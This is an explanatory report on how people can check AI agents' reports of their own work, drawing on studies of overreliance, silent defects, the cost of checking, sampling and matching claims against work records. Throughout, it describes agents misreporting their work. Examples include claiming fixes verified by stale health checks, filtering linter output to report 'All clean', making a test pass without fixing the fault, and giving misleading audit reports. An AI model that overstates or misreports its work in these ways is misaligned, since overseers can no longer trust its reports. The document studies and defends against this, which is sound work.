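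Explanations that are only text can also raise confidence. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a large experiment in which Kim and colleagues varied whether a language model explained its answers. When it did, people rated the answers more highly, asked fewer follow-up questions and relied on the answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Tone is little help either, because an invented answer can be as fluent and confident as a correct one. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research finding that wording that expresses uncertainty can reduce overreliance. However, this helps only if the agent sounds less certain when it is wrong, and one of their interviewees described an agent that was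 very confident in its wrong explanations too.

Some people are willing to skip checking after very little experience of a tool. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to spend about 15 minutes with CoSLR. It helps researchers search for papers and drafts a review of them, with the user's approval required at several stages. Participants then rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Those who gave higher ratings also tended to expect larger time savings, though nobody had completed a review with the tool.

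Respondents stated this attitude in a usability survey. The researchers did not plant errors or observe who checked what, so the result doesn't show that anyone accepted a wrong summary. But each of CoSLR's approval stages required only one confirmation, so a user who already trusts unchecked output could pass all of them without verifying anything.

### Real evidence for a different claim

Many reports come with genuine evidence, such as a passing test or a green status light, that doesn't establish the outcome the reader cares about. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used when reviewing finished work:

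- The agent's plan is a faithful account of what it did.
- Passing tests guarantee that the code is correct.
- A quick look over the output, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes will reveal any problems.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent in unfamiliar territory.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when their results were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

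The developers relied on tests because reading test results is much faster than reading code. Several recognised that this method is only as good as the tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, nobody would need to look at the code. That would work only if the tests captured everything the user wants, which is hard to achieve.

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on what happens when the tests don't catch every fault. Their analysis covers 36 people with at least basic Python, the programming language used in the study, who each received six short tasks. An agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file, and the participant could inspect it, change it, run it or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass hidden checks before the participant could hand it in. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only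 basic functionality. In two of the tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the checks fail, with a comment exposing the problem. In the other two it had a "silent defect", which broke a less obvious requirement but did not make the checks fail.

Participants left the silent defect unresolved in 43 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They often ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

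The share of silent defects that participants resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect rather than checking.

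Larger collections of tests can mislead in the same way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a working agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 checks of its rules, all of which passed during most of the silent failures its operators recorded. The most productive way to detect failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would. This comparison between tests and people is partly circular, since the recorded failures were ones the tests had missed, but it shows that a product can visibly fail while thousands of tests pass.

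### Errors are harder to catch when they are rare

People who monitor a system for a rare signal are more likely to miss it the rarer it is and the longer they watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes both effects as well documented. People searching images also often miss rare targets (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, "Rare items often missed in visual searches", cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

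Nobody seems to have tested directly how the rarity of errors affects people who read work reports. Errors were common in the experiments above. The agent's code was faulty in four of Dissanayake and colleagues' six tasks, and half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong. But only about 7% of the success claims by Advani's customer-service agents were false, according to the estimate in the previous section. If the older research applies to work reports, people reading those claims would catch a smaller share of the false ones than the experiments suggest. The effect could be weaker in real work, where a reader has more to lose from a mistake than a laboratory volunteer does.

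Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review the messages. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They missed false statements and omissions at roughly the same rate.

### A run of good reports lowers attention

When false reports are rare, a reader will often see many accurate ones in a row. If 7% of success claims are false and the errors are independent, the chance that ten consecutive claims are all true is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described the effect of such a run: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

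Their experiment suggests that a visible failure restores attention only briefly. Participants caught silent defects in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the 11 tasks came from just six people, and overall, participants caught roughly two in five silent defects both before and after the visible failure. The result justifies further investigation but doesn't establish how quickly attention fades.

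Learning the true outcome may have had a more lasting effect. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51% on the other three, though practice could also explain the improvement. Participants' confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 before this feedback and 4.09 afterwards.

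These results partly fit an older model by Bonnie Muir, in which trust in a machine grows in stages as it repeatedly performs well and declines when it fails. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) cautions that there is little evidence of how trust in conversational AI behaves in real use. People can also overreact to a failure. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. A reader who has just caught a false report may therefore start rejecting good ones.

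### From scepticism to verification to reliance

Blanchard and colleagues divide the reader's response into scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an output may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which a reader may attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the output affect a decision. The process can fail at each stage. The participant who noticed the unofficial website was sceptical but didn't verify. In the pizza task, the agent's log listed three items as added to the order, but the basket held only two. The participant's attempt at verification failed because they read and believed the log, which contained the same false claim.

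The table lists the main interventions that Blanchard and colleagues review, and the link each one chiefly targets.

| Intervention | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes | Scepticism | Medical students were no less influenced by its diagnostic advice |
| Discrediting AI as a source in advance | Scepticism | General trust in AI fell, but specific false claims kept their influence |
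| Making people think before they accept a suggestion | Scepticism | Overreliance fell |
| Adding sources to an answer | Attempted verification | People relied less on wrong answers |
| Describing where the AI system tends to fail | Successful verification | People detected more errors in three kinds of task |

Most of these studies measured only reliance, so the researchers often had to infer which link had changed. The studies were also mostly about chatbot answers and AI advice, not reports on work an agent had done. Still, general warnings are the easiest measure for an organisation to add and had the weakest effects. Islam and colleagues also note that people rated interfaces that forced them to think as less useful than ones that let them act quickly.

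A reader who becomes suspicious of everything will also reject correct reports, so lower reliance is not always an improvement. In an experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI.

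Research on explanations has had similarly mixed results. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze-solving experiments with simulated AI advice and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the advice easier to check. Some later results fit this account. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations alone increased reliance on wrong answers. Sources, which make checking easier, reduced it, as did visible inconsistencies in an explanation. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues on diabetes prediction, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

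The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin, who also co-authored the maze experiments, complicates this account, because checking became faster without exposing more errors. This is probably because an easier check helps only if it covers the part of the work that is wrong. Anyone can trace a suggested route through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. But an answer from the web may be wrong because of a page the agent never opened, and links to the pages it did open won't reveal that. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

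### When accepting an unchecked report is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the developers' rules of thumb are necessary adaptations, not laziness. The two researchers who analysed the interviews at first disagreed about whether these rules were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but they settled on calling them imperfect but necessary for a good-enough review. The developers also checked more carefully when more was at stake. One was content to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system.

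Accepting a report without checking it is reasonable when an error would matter little, when someone would notice it and could undo it before it did harm, and when the reader has good evidence that the agent usually succeeds at this kind of task. Code for a demonstration can meet all of these conditions, because the developer will soon see whether it runs. A claim to have audited every file for security faults meets none of them. A missed fault may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and Smyth and colleagues found that agents often left files unread on demanding review tasks and usually gave a misleading report when they did.

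Evidence about past success has to come from cases where someone learned the true outcome. A hundred accepted reports with no complaints are a good record only if someone would have noticed the false ones. In the silent-defect tasks, most participants would have counted their failures as successes.

A single wrong acceptance doesn't show that a reader's general practice is unreasonable, since any policy short of checking everything will let some errors through. The practice is easier to judge over a series of reports. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), following Schemmer and colleagues, describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct output and overriding incorrect output case by case. This suggests comparing how often a reader accepts true reports with how often they accept false ones. With the usual display in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, participants accepted 22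 of 24 correct answers and 11 of 24 wrong ones. Their review was far from reliable, but it separated good answers from bad, which accepting everything would not have done.

A log of approvals doesn't show whether the reader examined each report or waved it through. An organisation has to establish whether at least some of the reports are true, either by rechecking a sample after acceptance or by planting known errors. A reader who accepts false reports about as often as true ones, in work where errors matter, is overrelying on the AI.

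The silent-defect tasks showed that readers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. How thoroughly they think they checked is more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. Readers who notice that they checked a report less thoroughly than usual therefore have some reason to go back to it.

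Behaviour can also reveal overreliance. In a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Liu and colleagues planted false information in an AI system's responses and logged how 77 people worked with them. Those who overrelied most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the initial step of understanding the task, and accept false information even after hesitating over it. Accepting a claim after hesitating is an especially strong sign of overreliance when the stakes are high and checking is easy, because the reader already had a reason to check.

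Before accepting a report, readers can also ask what they would have seen if the claim were false. In the aquarium task, a reader who only reread the agent's steps would have seen the same sensible process whether or not the youth price was correct, but looking up the price on the official site could have shown that the agent's figure was an estimate.

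## Deciding how much to check

Checking is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let p be the chance that a report contains an error that matters to the decision, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss the reader avoids by finding it before acting, and c the cost of the check. On average the check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

L and c must be in the same unit, such as hours of work or money. If someone would discover the error later anyway, L is only the extra loss from discovering it late.

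*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices, bank statements and similar documents. A person should review a field, such as an amount, when p − r > c ÷ L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after the review. If reviewers miss some errors but never introduce any, r equals p × (1 − d) and the two rules are the same. Reviewers who sometimes change a right amount to a wrong one raise r, which makes review less valuable. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how reviewers perform, but it shows why a single cut-off, such as "check everything below 90% confidence", is rarely the best policy when fields have different losses and review costs.

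### A worked example

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the coding reports they sampled. Nobody has measured how many of those reports would have led to a bad decision, so assume that a quarter would. That makes p about 0.09. Assume also that a check takes 15 minutes and finds 70% of the errors that matter. The loss at which the check breaks even is then

L = c ÷ (p × d) = 0.25 hours ÷ (0.0925 × 0.7) ≈ 3.9 hours

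Under these assumptions, the check is worth doing if acting on a wrong report would waste more than about four hours. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Loss above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 hours |
| All reports with an unfaithful claim matter, not a quarter | 1.0 hour |
| One in 20 of them matters | 19 hours |
| The check finds 39% of errors, not 70% | 6.9 hours |
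| The check takes 5 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| The check takes an hour | 15 hours |

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved 39% of silent defects, so a detection rate of 70% may be optimistic for a reader who only looks over the work. Halving either p or d doubles the break-even loss, and halving the cost of the check halves it. The most uncertain input is the share of unfaithful claims that matter. An organisation could estimate it by reviewing the false reports it has already found and counting how many would have changed a decision.

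The same arithmetic helps the reader choose how thorough a check should be, as long as they credit a longer check only with the additional errors it finds. Suppose a 5-minute look finds 30% of the errors that matter, a 15-minute check finds 70% and an hour's check finds 95%. With p still at 0.0925, the best choices are as follows.

| Loss from a wrong acceptance | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 3 hours | No check |
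| 3 to 4.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 4.5 to 32 hours | 15 minutes |
| Over 32 hours | An hour |

Extending the check from 15 minutes to an hour finds only another quarter of the errors, so the longer check is justified only if missed errors would cause a much larger loss.

The rule also relies on averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 400 hours as equal to a certain loss of four. This is reasonable only for an organisation that can absorb the larger loss. Lonkar therefore adds fixed limits. The owner of a process sets a maximum error rate for each critical kind of field, such as amounts or account identifiers, and the software may not run without review if it exceeds any of these limits, however well it performs overall.

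### What a false claim costs afterwards

L is often the hardest input to estimate. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from 286 cases in which developers challenged unfaithful claims. After the challenge, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 further user turns (median 3) and 12.71 minutes of recorded time (median 5.57). The slowest tenth of cases each took more than 32 minutes.

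These minutes cover the time when the agent was responding or running tools, during which the developer may have been doing something else. They leave out the gaps before the developer's next message, when the developer may have been reading, thinking or testing, so they don't measure human labour time.

If 12.71 minutes were the whole loss, the check in the example would take 15 minutes and save an average of only 49 seconds, so it would be better to accept the report and fix any problem later. But the sample contains only errors that a user noticed and raised in the conversation. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the user could see that the pull request, the proposed change awaiting approval, still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded the work to the main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, and its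 first attempt to correct this also failed. The repair took fairly little effort because the user was still there and could see the conflict. An error that surfaces after a release could cause a far greater loss.

The figures also include some work that the task required anyway, such as uploading the changes to the right place, so the false report didn't cause all of the recorded time. For both reasons, 12.71 minutes is a poor general estimate of L. It is most useful when the reader will see a failure almost immediately and can ask the agent to fix it.

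### Which claims to check first

The claims in a report to check first are those that trigger a merge, a payment, a publication or a deletion, because the reader is about to act on them. Yang and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what people accept, merge, deploy or build on. In one of their cases, an agent said that a fix to a release process was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so anyone relying on the claim would have wrongly believed that the merged version contained it.

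Among these claims, those that lead to irreversible actions take priority. If the reader can undo an action, the loss is limited to what it takes to undo it and any harm done in the meantime. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists reversibility, expected consequence, novelty and quality of evidence among the factors that should send a case to a person. The check must also happen early enough to affect the outcome, because a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result.

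Claims that later work will build on are the next priority, ahead of claims in reports that nobody will use again. Suppose a false claim takes half an hour to fix today, and each later task based on it adds another half-hour of rework. After eight such tasks, the loss is four and a half hours, which is enough to justify the 15-minute check in the example.

This order is a shortcut for estimating L, and it can be wrong. Deleting a temporary file is irreversible but harmless, while a reversible payment to the wrong supplier may take weeks to recover. When the shortcut gives an odd result, the reader can compare the expected savings directly. The next table does this with invented figures for an imagined report from an agent that handles supplier accounts.

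| Claim | p | d | L | Cost of check | Expected saving | Saving per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's new bank details are genuine | 2% | 90% | 100 hours | 10 min | 108 min | 10.8 min |
| Last month's ledger balances | 10% | 70% | 10 hours | 20 min | 42 min | 2.1 min |
| The supplier's postal address is up to date | 10% | 95% | 30 min | 3 min | 2.9 min | 0.95 min |

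The reader should check the bank details first because a payment depends on them, even though they are the least likely to be wrong. The address check takes slightly more time than it saves, so the reader should skip it.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this ranking for groups of AI workers that vote on an answer. When every check takes the same effort and the total effort is fixed, it is best to start with the checks expected to reduce the error rate most. Where checks take different amounts of time, as in the table, ranking them by saving per minute is a reasonable substitute. The reduction is the voters' error rate minus the checker's, so a doubtful case is a poor choice if the checker is likely to make the same mistake. The model includes situations in which a shared failure affects the workers and the checker is wrong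 half the time, or always. Similarly, a reader who doesn't understand a technical claim may do better to spend the time on a claim they can settle.

### Using a quick signal to choose reports

So far, p has been an average for a whole class of reports. If a quick signal can distinguish risky reports from safe ones, the reader can check fewer reports. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* works out how to use such a signal when a thorough check is also available.

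The policy in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) is to accept the answer if the signal is above an upper cut-off, reject it if the signal is below a lower one, and run the thorough check in between.

Let w be the probability, according to the quick signal, that the answer is correct. Let a be the loss from a wrong acceptance and b the loss from a wrong rejection, measured on a scale where a thorough check counts as a loss of 1. Accepting then has an expected loss of a × (1 − w), and rejecting has an expected loss of b × w. Accepting is better than checking when w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting is better than checking when w is below 1/b. If a is 20 and b is 4, the reader should accept above 95%, reject below 25% and check the rest. The upper cut-off is the earlier expected-loss rule, assuming that the thorough check never misses an error. The lower one adds an option that readers of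 work reports often have, sending doubtful work back without spending time on it.

The policy depends on the signal being accurate, and an AI system's stated confidence often isn't. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling accounts, and scored 5,093 items of output. Ahuja measured how much a person would still need to review to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. When a tool gave no confidence ratings, the reviewer would need to check every item, having no basis for choosing what to skip. When the tool had to cite its sources and rate its confidence, the share to review fell to 49%.

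Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half, as an organisation would have to do after a pilot. Errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. If the cut-off had been chosen with the errors already known, the estimated share of cases to review would have been 40%, so estimates made in hindsight are too optimistic. Asking the model to recheck its own output reduced the share to 44%, but errors then stayed within the limit in only 16 configurations, and the work took 2.3 times as long as with the plain tool.

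The confidence ratings were weakest on a task that resembles reporting. When the models summarised long documents, their ratings scored 0.52, where 0.5 means the ratings separate right from wrong no better than chance. Most of the other tasks used clean synthetic documents, so real paperwork may need more review than these figures suggest. An organisation should therefore test whether a signal predicts errors in its own reports before using it to decide which reports to leave unchecked.

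### Sampling when there are many reports

An organisation that receives thousands of low-stakes reports can check a random sample to estimate how many are wrong. If a share e of the reports is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that n checks find no wrong reports is (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose a reviewer checks 30 reports and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. If e is the error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 30 reports is (1 − e)³⁰, which equals 5% when e is 9.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean checks, which gives 10% here. If 7% of reports were wrong, about the share of false success claims estimated earlier from Advani's customer-service data, a reviewer would still have an 11% chance of finding no errors in 30 checks.

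The same formula gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The last column assumes the reviewer finds only 70% of the errors in the reports they check.

| Share of reports that are wrong | Checks needed if the reviewer misses nothing | Checks needed if the reviewer finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

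Checking a random sample of reports shows how common errors are but corrects few of them. If 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong and a reviewer checks 59 at random, the sample will contain about three of the wrong ones. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors will catch about two, and the other 48 or so will get through. At 15 minutes each, the checks will take nearly 15 hours. They are worth that time mainly because they give the organisation its own estimate of p, which it can use to decide whether to check the remaining reports.

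### When a random sample misleads

Random sampling works badly for rare, severe errors. If one report in 1,000 leads to a disastrous deletion, a random sample of 59 has a 94% chance of missing it. Checking every report that leads to a deletion, or at least sampling those reports more heavily, works better. To estimate the overall error rate, the organisation must then weight each group's results by its share of all reports. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports lead to payments, and reviewers check all 50 and find five errors. They also check 95 of the other 950 and find two. The unweighted error rate is 4.8% (seven errors in 145 checks), but the weighted estimate for all 1,000 reports is 2.5%, because reports that led to payments were overrepresented in the sample.

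Some failures are too rare to show up in any realistic sample. Jarmak argues that a clean local record may never justify giving an agent more freedom to take actions that risk such failures, because the organisation would need more observations than it could ever collect. A person should keep approving those actions, even after a long run without errors.

The formulas also assume that errors are independent, which may not be true of related reports. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from the same supplier template as separate trials. Likewise, thirty reports on one codebase or one type of refund can all be right for the same reason, so checking them can reveal little about reports on other work.

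A good record also stops being valid when the model or the task changes. Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action and reconsidering how much to check after a change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace login credentials. Ahuja found that one model was right on 93% of items across all the document tasks but on only 32% in account reconciliation. A random sample made up mostly of the easier tasks would have made the model look dependable.

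A single demonstration is even weaker evidence. Of the 72 configurations in that study, 57 produced at least one completely correct run, but only 32 also met the study's requirements for regular use, which included accuracy across repeated runs. An organisation that approves an agent after one impressive report knows that the agent can succeed, but still has little basis for estimating p.

Organisations that use an automated monitor to choose reports for review also need to sample the ones it passes. Otherwise they can count its false alarms but not the errors it misses. Even a low rate of false alarms can fill the review queue. As Jarmak points out, a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions.

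### When the person checking does not bear the loss

People with different stakes get different answers from the expected-loss rule. An employee spends time checking a report, while the employer may bear most of the loss if it goes unchecked. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically.

In their model, a worker with one task chooses whether to delegate it to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the output. More effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. If the AI system succeeds with probability a, the worker succeeds with probability h, and the check finds an error with probability d, the chance of success after delegation is

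a + (1 − a) × d × h

The worker chooses whatever is best for them, given what they gain from success, what they lose from failure and the effort involved. The organisation has its own gains and losses from the result, and it counts only part of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

The example values in Huang and colleagues' paper show how the worker and the organisation can disagree. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the organisation, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 2 units of the worker's effort.

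| Effect of delegating without checking | Worker | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Success is 10 percentage points less likely | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| The worker saves effort | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Total | +0.6 | −2.0 |

The worker gains by delegating, but the organisation would have been better off without the AI system. Suppose the worker could make a check that costs them 0.8 units and finds a fifth of the AI system's errors. Its expected benefit to the worker is 0.6, so they skip it. The check would be worthwhile for the organisation, for which the expected benefit is 1.3 and the cost is 0.24. Both apply the expected-loss rule correctly, but with different values of L and c.

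The main result is that workers fall into three groups. Those who are quick at the task but poor at checking do it by hand. Those who are slow at the task and poor at checking delegate it and accept the output unchecked. Those who are good enough at checking delegate and check. A small change in ability can move a worker abruptly from one group to another, and this can leave the organisation worse off even though it never harms the worker. A better AI system can make this worse because more poor checkers may start to delegate. A slight improvement in checking ability can also make it worse, if a worker stops doing the task by hand before they can catch enough errors for delegation to benefit the organisation. All of this can happen without automation bias or laziness.

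The switches are abrupt partly because the worker's payoff in the model changes in proportion to the amount delegated, so if delegating a little is beneficial, delegating everything is better. When Huang and colleagues add a term that lowers the payoff more as delegation increases, some workers delegate only part of the work and the change is smoother, but the conflict between worker and organisation remains.

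They also illustrate how real data could supply the model's inputs, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician identified all 14 conditions correctly in 44.7% of the cases when working alone and in 39.5% with access to the AI system's output. The AI system's own output was fully correct in 36.8%. In the model, these results imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI system's errors and should have worked alone. The example does not test the theory. Its estimated time saving from AI depends on an adjustment, because the recorded time was longer with the AI output than without it.

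The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It covers one worker and one task, with no colleague to catch what the worker misses. It treats checking ability as fixed, so workers neither improve with practice nor lose skill by delegating. It assumes that a checker never mistakes correct work for an error, and the researchers excluded the few X-ray cases in which the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer. In the model, the chance of finding an error depends only on the worker's ability and effort. The model doesn't include a work report, so it can't show how a confident but false one would change that chance.

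## Checking the report against the record of the work

A reader who has decided to check a report can often settle its most important claims from the work record within a few minutes, without redoing the work. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Mark the claims on which the decision rests.
3. Find the record that bears on each marked claim.
4. Ask whether that record concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.
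5. Write down what remains unverified.

### From the report to the record

The report "I fixed the login fault, all tests pass and the change is live" splits easily into three claims, but a single phrase or number can also contain claims that are easy to miss. Yang and colleagues describe a report that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code loaded more only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. Another report listed "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip. That count contains seven claims, one for each location, and one of them was false. At a button on a chart, the agent had imported the tooltip's code but never used it.

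Which claims to mark depends on the decision the reader has to make. Someone about to tell customers that they can log in again needs to know that the change is live. A colleague who will build on the login code needs to know that the repair works. The table shows where each could check.

| Claim | Record to open | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| "I fixed the login fault" | The changed code, and a test that reproduces the fault | The fault the user reported, in the circumstances in which it occurred |
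| "All tests pass" | The complete test output | The version delivered, with the login tests included |
| "The change is live" | The deployment log | The version now running and the version that contains the fix |

The reader should open the record itself instead of relying on the agent's description of it. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* describes how a user checked an agent's thorough, believable report of 474 deletions from a folder of notes it had been sent to tidy. The user opened the commit, a saved set of changes in the version history, and counted the deletions. They then confirmed that four of the files the agent claimed to have kept were still there, and compared eight rows of a new spreadsheet with the original notes. Everything matched. The check covered only a small sample of the contents, but it tested the total, the exceptions and the quality of the copying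 separately.

The record must come from a system the agent cannot edit, because an agent that can edit the record can make it match a false report.

### Matching the object, version and conditions

Agents often do real work and then overstate it, so a false claim will usually have some genuine record behind it. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes each piece of test evidence by the version of the code that ran, the check that ran, the stage it reached, the operation it exercised and the sign of success it detected. A passing test supports a claim only as far as these details match the claim.

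One of Gao's examples comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back and send it in batches, and a "flush" command sends the held text immediately. In one part of Django, this command had no effect. An agent made the program flush whenever it wrote text, but left the command itself broken. Django's test writes text, issues the command, writes again and then checks whether any flush has occurred. The writes alone now triggered a flush, so the test passed and the agent claimed a fix. Its change also caused an error with outputs that have no flush command, which had worked before.

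In another Django task, an agent claimed a fix although both of the requested test suites had crashed before running any tests. The agent's edit had broken a function that the testing program needed to start. Such a crash is neither a pass nor a fail, so a reader should count the claim as unverified. Gao's cases come from a small number of software faults and don't show how often either problem occurs.

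A report can also give a correct verdict but describe the evidence incorrectly, and a reader who checks only the verdict will miss the error. Gao gave two models evidence from 16 checks, some of it incomplete, and asked them to report the result and how far it applied. All 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 of the responses misstated facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence supported.

Under the standard in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), an agent may call its work verified only if a relevant check ran after the final change, on the version it delivered. A reader can often check this by comparing the time of the last test with the time of the last edit. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Four of the six contradicted reports on newly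 built agents also contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form.

Records also go out of date. The writer with the 474 deletions returned to a project whose notes listed 14 code repositories still to be converted. A two-minute check showed that some had since been emptied and several new ones were missing from the list. Jarmak warns that an agent working from such material can claim that work is complete, and that this claim can match everything the agent was given but still be false about the current state.

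After comparing the claim with the record, the reader can mark it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Some claims stay unresolved even when a result exists. In one task reviewed for *Knowing When to Stop*, a link checker returned an error. The task included a deliberately broken link, so the error could have been the right result, but the output did not show clearly whether the part the agent had changed was working.

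Requiring direct confirmation of every detail would leave too many claims unresolved. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported that an installation command had created a particular file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

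A note on what remains open can be one sentence, such as "The tests pass on the new version, but I have not confirmed that it is running." Whoever takes over the work then knows what to check next.

### Three reports with real evidence behind them

In three of Yang and colleagues' cases, the agent had real evidence, but it did not support the agent's claim. The researchers did not measure how long these claims take to check, so the times below are estimates for a reader who has access to the record and knows where to look.

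In the "deployed and healthy" case mentioned earlier, the reader saw a claim that a fix for a live service was running. The health result behind it was for an older commit, and the new build had not started. To check the claim, the reader needs to compare the commit that contains the fix with the one listed in the health result. This should take a minute or two if the deployment page shows both, and perhaps five if the reader has to search the logs. Checking only that the service responded would not have helped, because the old version was working.

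In the pull-request case from the previous section, the reader saw "Done" after 225 passing tests, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong branch (a line of work in the version history). The reader can check the claim on the pull request page, which shows the branch it tracks and the latest commit it has received. Opening the page and comparing the commits should take about a minute. The tests could not have revealed the mistake, because they checked the code and not where the agent had sent it. After the eventual repair, the pull request pointed to the merge commit and showed no conflicts, which would have justified "Done".

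An agent ran Biome, a linter (a program that inspects code for errors and poor formatting), but filtered its output to show only lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", alongside a successful build and a successful check of the translated text. But the line shows only that Biome ran and changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same kind of summary when it has found problems. The unfiltered output would show whether Biome found any. If the agent did not save it, the reader can run Biome again on the same version, which should take a minute or two, including reading any errors.

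Short checks like these are worth doing even when fairly little is at stake. Under the assumptions of the previous section's worked example, a two-minute check that caught the same share of errors as the 15-minute one would, on average, save more time than it took if a wrong acceptance would waste more than about half an hour. The check will take much longer for someone who needs a colleague to find the log or explain it.

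### Asking for a report that can be checked

Much of the effort in checking a report goes into working out which version a claim concerns and where its evidence is. The agent can supply this information when it writes the report. Yang and colleagues propose that, for each claim that something is finished or works, the agent should state which version or object the claim concerns, the conditions under which it checked the claim, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. An organisation can include this request in its agents' instructions.

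A bad report on the pull request might read:

> Done. I merged the latest changes, all 225 tests pass and the branch is pushed.

Here is the same report rewritten, with invented names and identifiers:

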